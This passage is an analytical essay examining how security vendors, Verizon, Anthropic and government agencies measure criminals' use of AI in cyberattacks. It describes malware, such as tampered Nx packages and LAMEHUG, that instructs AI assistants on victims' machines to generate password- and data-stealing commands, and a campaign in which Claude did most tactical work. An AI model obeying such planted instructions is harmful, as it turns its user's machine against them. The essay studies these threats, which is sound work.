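That doesn't show whether AI caused the extra attacks, because CrowdStrike doesn't compare the groups that used AI with similar groups that didn't. Selection is also a problem. A group that attacks 200 customers gives CrowdStrike many more chances to find an AI-written script than a group that attacks five, so the busiest groups are the most likely to be labeled as using AI.

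PUNK SPIDER was the most active group in 2025 among those that extort large organisations with ransomware. Its intrusions rose 134% to 198, which implies about 85 the year before. CrowdStrike found that in its attacks the group used scripts generated by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup systems, and scripts probably written by DeepSeek to shut down databases and destroy evidence. The scripts presumably saved time. But the group also encrypted victims' files from machines without security software, which doesn't require AI, and CrowdStrike doesn't estimate how much the scripts or this technique contributed to the rise.

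The same 134% appears in CrowdStrike's chart of AI threats, which shows the growth in incidents for four groups. The chart also shows an increase of 109%, which fits the statement that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's activity had doubled. The chart therefore seems to count all of these groups' incidents, whether or not they involved AI, and the 89% figure may be based on the same kind of count.

In a blog post on the day of publication, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote only of attacks "by AI-enabled adversaries", but some news coverage used the looser wording of its press release headline. Palmer (2026) reported in the Infosecurity Magazine article *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

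The press release also links AI to breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average for criminals fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025. But it had been falling for years, from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022 and 62 in 2023, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of 2022. The 2025 fall was proportionally the largest, so AI may have contributed. The release also mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes. The attacker, CHATTY SPIDER, used a phone call, Quick Assist and ordinary file-transfer tools, and the report's timeline does not mention AI.

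### AI operating on victims' machines

The 2026 report has stronger evidence in cases where malicious code contained instructions for an AI model. In August 2025 an unidentified attacker published tampered versions of Nx, a set of tools that programmers use to build software. The code searched the programmer's computer for AI assistants such as Claude and Gemini and instructed them to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to the attack at more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code.

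CrowdStrike's summary describes this as attackers exploiting AI tools at more than 90 organisations. That goes slightly further than the evidence, since the code could run on a computer with no AI assistant installed. The number also shows how many organisations one campaign reached, not how many times criminals separately decided to use AI.

FANCY BEAR, a Russian state group, built similar instructions into LAMEHUG, a program it used against Ukrainian government bodies in mid-2025. LAMEHUG prompted Qwen, a Chinese model, for commands to collect information about the computer and copy documents. CrowdStrike judged that using the model looked like an experiment and made LAMEHUG no more effective than traditional malware. CrowdStrike also reported evidence that some attackers had used Claude Code with little human oversight, but not at scale. Overall, it concluded that AI mainly improved existing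 methods and had not created new kinds of attack.

### Later claims from 2026

In August, six months after that judgement, CrowdStrike (2026) announced its 2026 Threat Hunting Report and described AI as "embedded across modern adversary operations". The announcement gives examples of attackers using AI to generate commands and cites one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. It does not give the share of intrusions that involved AI.

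CrowdStrike reports that leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by humans. A lead is activity that CrowdStrike's analysts think is worth investigating, and it may turn out to be harmless. Many companies now run their own AI agents, and an employee's coding agent can behave in ways that look suspicious. The figure also compares only growth rates, so it doesn't show how common these leads were.

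CrowdStrike also reported that vishing intrusions doubled in the first half of 2026. This time it listed them under attacks on login systems and did not credit AI. Chinese groups exploited serious software flaws within 24 hours of a demonstration being published, and CrowdStrike did present this speed as a sign of AI's importance. In February, it had reported that two of the same groups exploited a flaw within two days of its disclosure in December 2025, but it thought they were that fast because they probably had dedicated staff watching for new flaws. AI may have shortened the work since then, but the shorter time alone doesn't show that.

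In October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that stole data from financial institutions. Because the attacker is unknown, the case can't yet count as evidence about either criminals or states.

The largest claim came in December. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) attributes the figure in its title to George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive. Unlike the 89%, this is a share of attacks, which is closer to what most people want to know. If CrowdStrike's analysts found signs of AI in each of those attacks, that would be a remarkable change from 2023, when they rarely saw any. But if the figure includes every attack by a group known to use AI, it has the same weakness as the 89%. Its meaning also depends on whether "assisted" covers a translated email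 as well as an agent that breaks into a network.

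## Verizon's breach counts, AI-company records and official warnings

CrowdStrike's chief executive said in December 2026 what share of attacks involves AI. Working out that share requires a count of all attacks as well as the AI-assisted ones. Verizon has the broadest count of breaches, but its case records rarely show whether the attackers used AI, so its evidence on AI comes largely from partners.

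### AI-written emails in the 2025 report

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) covers 22,052 incidents, including 12,195 confirmed breaches. Its summary of findings covers criminals' use of AI in a few lines. According to the summary, generative AI had "still not taken over the world", but AI companies had reported criminals using it, and AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled.

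The doubling took two years, as Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025) also reports. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported that it happened in the past year, which makes the change look twice as fast.

In the summary of findings, Verizon credits the figure to "one of our partners" and doesn't explain how the partner recognised AI text. Mimecast, an email-security company, describes one method in *How ChatGPT Upended Email* (2024), though nothing identifies Mimecast as the partner. Its researchers built a detector from current emails, older emails and emails they had generated with AI. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT existed, so any of those that the detector flags are probably false alarms. teiss' article about the project, *How ChatGPT upended email*, puts the number of emails analysed at more than 20,000.

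False alarms matter a great deal when the true share is small. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails but also flags 4% of those written by people. These error rates are invented, as are the readings of 5% and 10% below, because Verizon reports only that the share doubled. The detector's reading is then:

measured share = 0.80 × true share + 0.04 × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives (measured share − 0.04) ÷ 0.76. For 10,000 malicious emails in each period, readings of 5% and 10% would break down like this:

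| | 5% reading | 10% reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written emails | 132 | 789 |
| AI-written emails flagged | 105 | 632 |
| Human-written emails | 9,868 | 9,211 |
| Human-written emails flagged | 395 | 368 |
| **Total flagged** | **500** | **1,000** |

The true share rises about sixfold, from about 1.3% to 7.9%, while the measured share only doubles. At the lower measured share, nearly four in five flagged emails are false alarms.

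The reading could also double while the true share stayed at 1.3%, if the false-alarm rate rose from 4% to about 9%, perhaps because people had begun to write more like chatbots. Missed AI emails distort the trend less. A detector that caught half of all AI emails and never raised a false alarm would report half the true share in both periods, so its reading would still double if the true share doubled.

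Security Magazine's *82% of all phishing emails utilized AI* (2025) reports that KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, found AI use in 82% of the phishing emails it analyzed from September 2024 to February 2025. This neither supports nor contradicts Verizon's figure, because a share can double from 1% to 2% or from 41% to 82%. The 82% also depends on what KnowBe4 counted as AI use, and emails wrongly flagged as using AI could inflate it.

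### What happened to phishing breaches

About 15% of breaches in the 2025 edition began with phishing, much the same as the year before. The figure is phishing's share of breaches, not the proportion of phishing attempts that worked, although CIO Dive described it as a stable rate of successful phishing. Verizon also leaves out breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders misusing their access, so the figure is a share of deliberate attacks that mostly came from outside.

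The raw counts are also inconclusive. Phishing accounted for 15% of the 9,891 breaches in that calculation, or about 1,480, and 16% of about 20,000 breaches in the 2026 edition, or roughly 3,200. The number of phishing breaches in the data more than doubled, but Verizon had also added contributors and begun collecting more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns.

Phishing's stable share of breaches is still some evidence against a dramatic effect from AI. If AI had made phishing much more successful while leaving other attacks unchanged, that share should have grown. The evidence is weaker if AI helped with every kind of attack.

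AI's fluent writing ought to help with business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Verizon cites FBI figures showing that victims transferred more than $6.3 billion in 2024. The total was rising, but the number of complaints, about 19,000, was similar to the previous two years, and the median loss had settled around $50,000. Verizon's analysts also saw attackers spending more time building familiarity with their victims, but thought this trend had gone on too long for AI to explain all of it.

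Chris Novak, a Verizon vice-president, told CIO Dive in an email that AI's impact on breach outcomes "remains limited". He added that no AI breakthrough yet required a major change in defences. This was a reasonable reading of the stable phishing share, but Verizon had no comparison of attacks made with and without AI, so it could not measure how limited the impact was.

### The 31% figure in the 2026 report

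Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 22,000 breaches. Attackers began 31% of them by exploiting a software flaw, with or without AI, up from 20% a year earlier.

Other headlines besides ThaiCERT's also attributed the whole share to AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* credits AI with helping hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* goes further and calls them AI-related breaches, although it also quotes the analysts as saying that AI was mainly scaling up techniques that defenders could already detect.

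The analysts' own data suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is that organisations had more known flaws to fix and fixed them more slowly. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median organisation had 16 of these to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

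Many of the flaws were also old. Verizon found that nearly half of the listed flaws with recent activity were exploited almost every day of the year. About 80% of these had been made public before 2024. Attackers didn't need AI to discover these older flaws, though it could have helped them write or adapt programs to exploit them.

The share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw had already grown by a third in the 2025 edition, partly because attackers targeted the devices that connect company networks to the internet. Some of the latest increase may come from the change in data collection. Verizon found in the 2025 edition that 70% of espionage breaches began with an exploited flaw, so adding more espionage cases could raise the overall share.

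The share of breaches that began with stolen passwords fell from 22% to 13%, partly because Verizon had added a category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story and deceives the victim in conversation, often by telephone. Without that category the share would have been 16%. Attackers abused stolen login details at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method of entry that Verizon tracked this way.

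Pretexting accounted for 6% of initial access, roughly the same as the year before. If cloned voices had made telephone deception much more successful, this share might have risen. But the category also covers conversations by email and text message, so a change in telephone attacks alone might not show in the figure.

Verizon said in its press release that AI was cutting the time attackers take to exploit known flaws from months to "mere hours". That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 edition, in which the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US list was five days, and zero for 17 flaws in internet-facing devices. These figures leave out flaws that never reached the list, but the wait was already far shorter than months for the flaws attackers used most.

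The report's most direct evidence on AI and exploitation comes from Anthropic's records of users it had sanctioned. Among 837 observations of users seeking Claude's help with breaking into systems, 32% concerned exploiting flaws. Verizon called this "concerning" because exploitation was also growing in its breach data. The 32% is a share of the techniques for which users sought help, while Verizon's 31% is a share of breaches, and neither figure measures how many breaches involved AI.

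The breach data also end before the release of the 2026 AI models that are much better at finding software flaws. Verizon's analysts revised part of the report in the spring to account for those models and advised organisations to prepare for a large number of patches. They offered this as a forecast for 2026, not as an explanation of the 31%.

### Anthropic's records of banned accounts

Anthropic's analysis for Verizon covers 793 "threat actors" from March 2025 to February 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study by Anthropic's researchers (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), extends the period to March 2026 and covers 832 banned accounts. These accounts may belong to fewer than 832 people, because one person can open several.

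Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators identified the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts during the same period but chose these because it had enough detail about what their users had done. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, such as disguising a malicious file or copying data from a compromised computer. This produced 13,873 observations.

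In the data Verizon used, the median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Selection probably raises the median, because a user whose account Anthropic closed after two suspicious questions would be less likely to provide enough detail for the study.

To find out whether AI was helping with familiar or unusual methods, Verizon counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue used each technique that users sought AI's help with. The median was 55. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Most users were therefore asking for help with things many existing tools could already do.

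This is good evidence that AI help mostly covered well-known techniques, but it can't rule out new ones. The researchers could only record activity that fitted the catalogue, so "rare" means rare among known methods. Guru and colleagues note that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links many steps and decides what to do next. Their example is the state-sponsored spying campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. The campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts the researchers rated medium risk.

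Such cases were unusual. Guru and colleagues found that 560 of the 832 accounts, or 67%, used Claude to develop malware, while only 54, or 6.5%, used it during a live intrusion to move from one machine to another inside a network.

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. They say this shows that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In the 11 months of data that Verizon analysed, fewer than 1% of accounts were rated high or critical, so the increase was mostly a move from low risk to medium.

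The score combines the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. Guru and colleagues add these parts instead of multiplying them, so an account can score well above zero with no known victim. In one of their hypothetical examples, an inexperienced user with no malicious intent accidentally produces a working attack program. Scoring accounts this way makes sense for a company deciding which ones need attention, but a rise in the scores doesn't show that successful crime has risen. The researchers say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

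The researchers' percentages describe the mix of accounts within a selected group, so they can't show that the researchers are right to conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing. The 832 accounts also can't show AI's share of all crime, which would require knowing how many criminals used Claude without being caught, how many used other models and how many used none.

Verizon compared Anthropic's records with its own breach counts. Phishing made up 44% of the break-in techniques users sought help with, but its share of breaches had barely changed in several years. Verizon's analysts suggested that AI might be helping less experienced groups reach a basic standard in English or the victim's language, without making their emails more successful against organisations. They noted that fraud against individuals could have become more successful without appearing in their data.

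### Official warnings in autumn 2026

Government agencies reported a change too recent for Verizon's 2026 edition to cover. If Verizon keeps to its usual schedule, the 2027 edition will cover cases only through October 2026 and so include just the first weeks of the change.

On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Trend Micro had already found resold access on criminal forums, but the use of open models suggests that criminals had become less dependent on the large AI companies.

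The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This agrees with Verizon's finding that AI mostly helped with known techniques. It also fits Trend Micro's forecast that criminals would improve existing methods, though not its expectation that they would do so at a steady pace. Even if most attacks fail, they can do more damage overall if lower costs let criminals target many more organisations.

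Japan's figures are the clearest, though they have the weakest link to AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. *Double Trouble* gives the counts behind the increase, which CrowdStrike does not do for its 89% figure. The increase is too large to be ordinary variation.

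But the regulator's figure covers all unauthorised access, with or without AI. Many of the cases are thought to involve AI, but that is a judgement separate from the count. There may also have been fewer attacks than reports, because one intrusion at a company that stores data for many others can lead each of them to report a breach. The British account of AI-assisted attacks rising from September makes AI a more plausible explanation for the Japanese increase, but it doesn't show how much of the increase AI caused.

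On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI itself described the campaigns as AI-enabled, and it can draw on investigations that private companies can't see, so its warning is somewhat credible even without published evidence. But "targeting" includes failed attempts, and the warning doesn't establish how many organisations the attackers broke into or whether they would have failed without AI.
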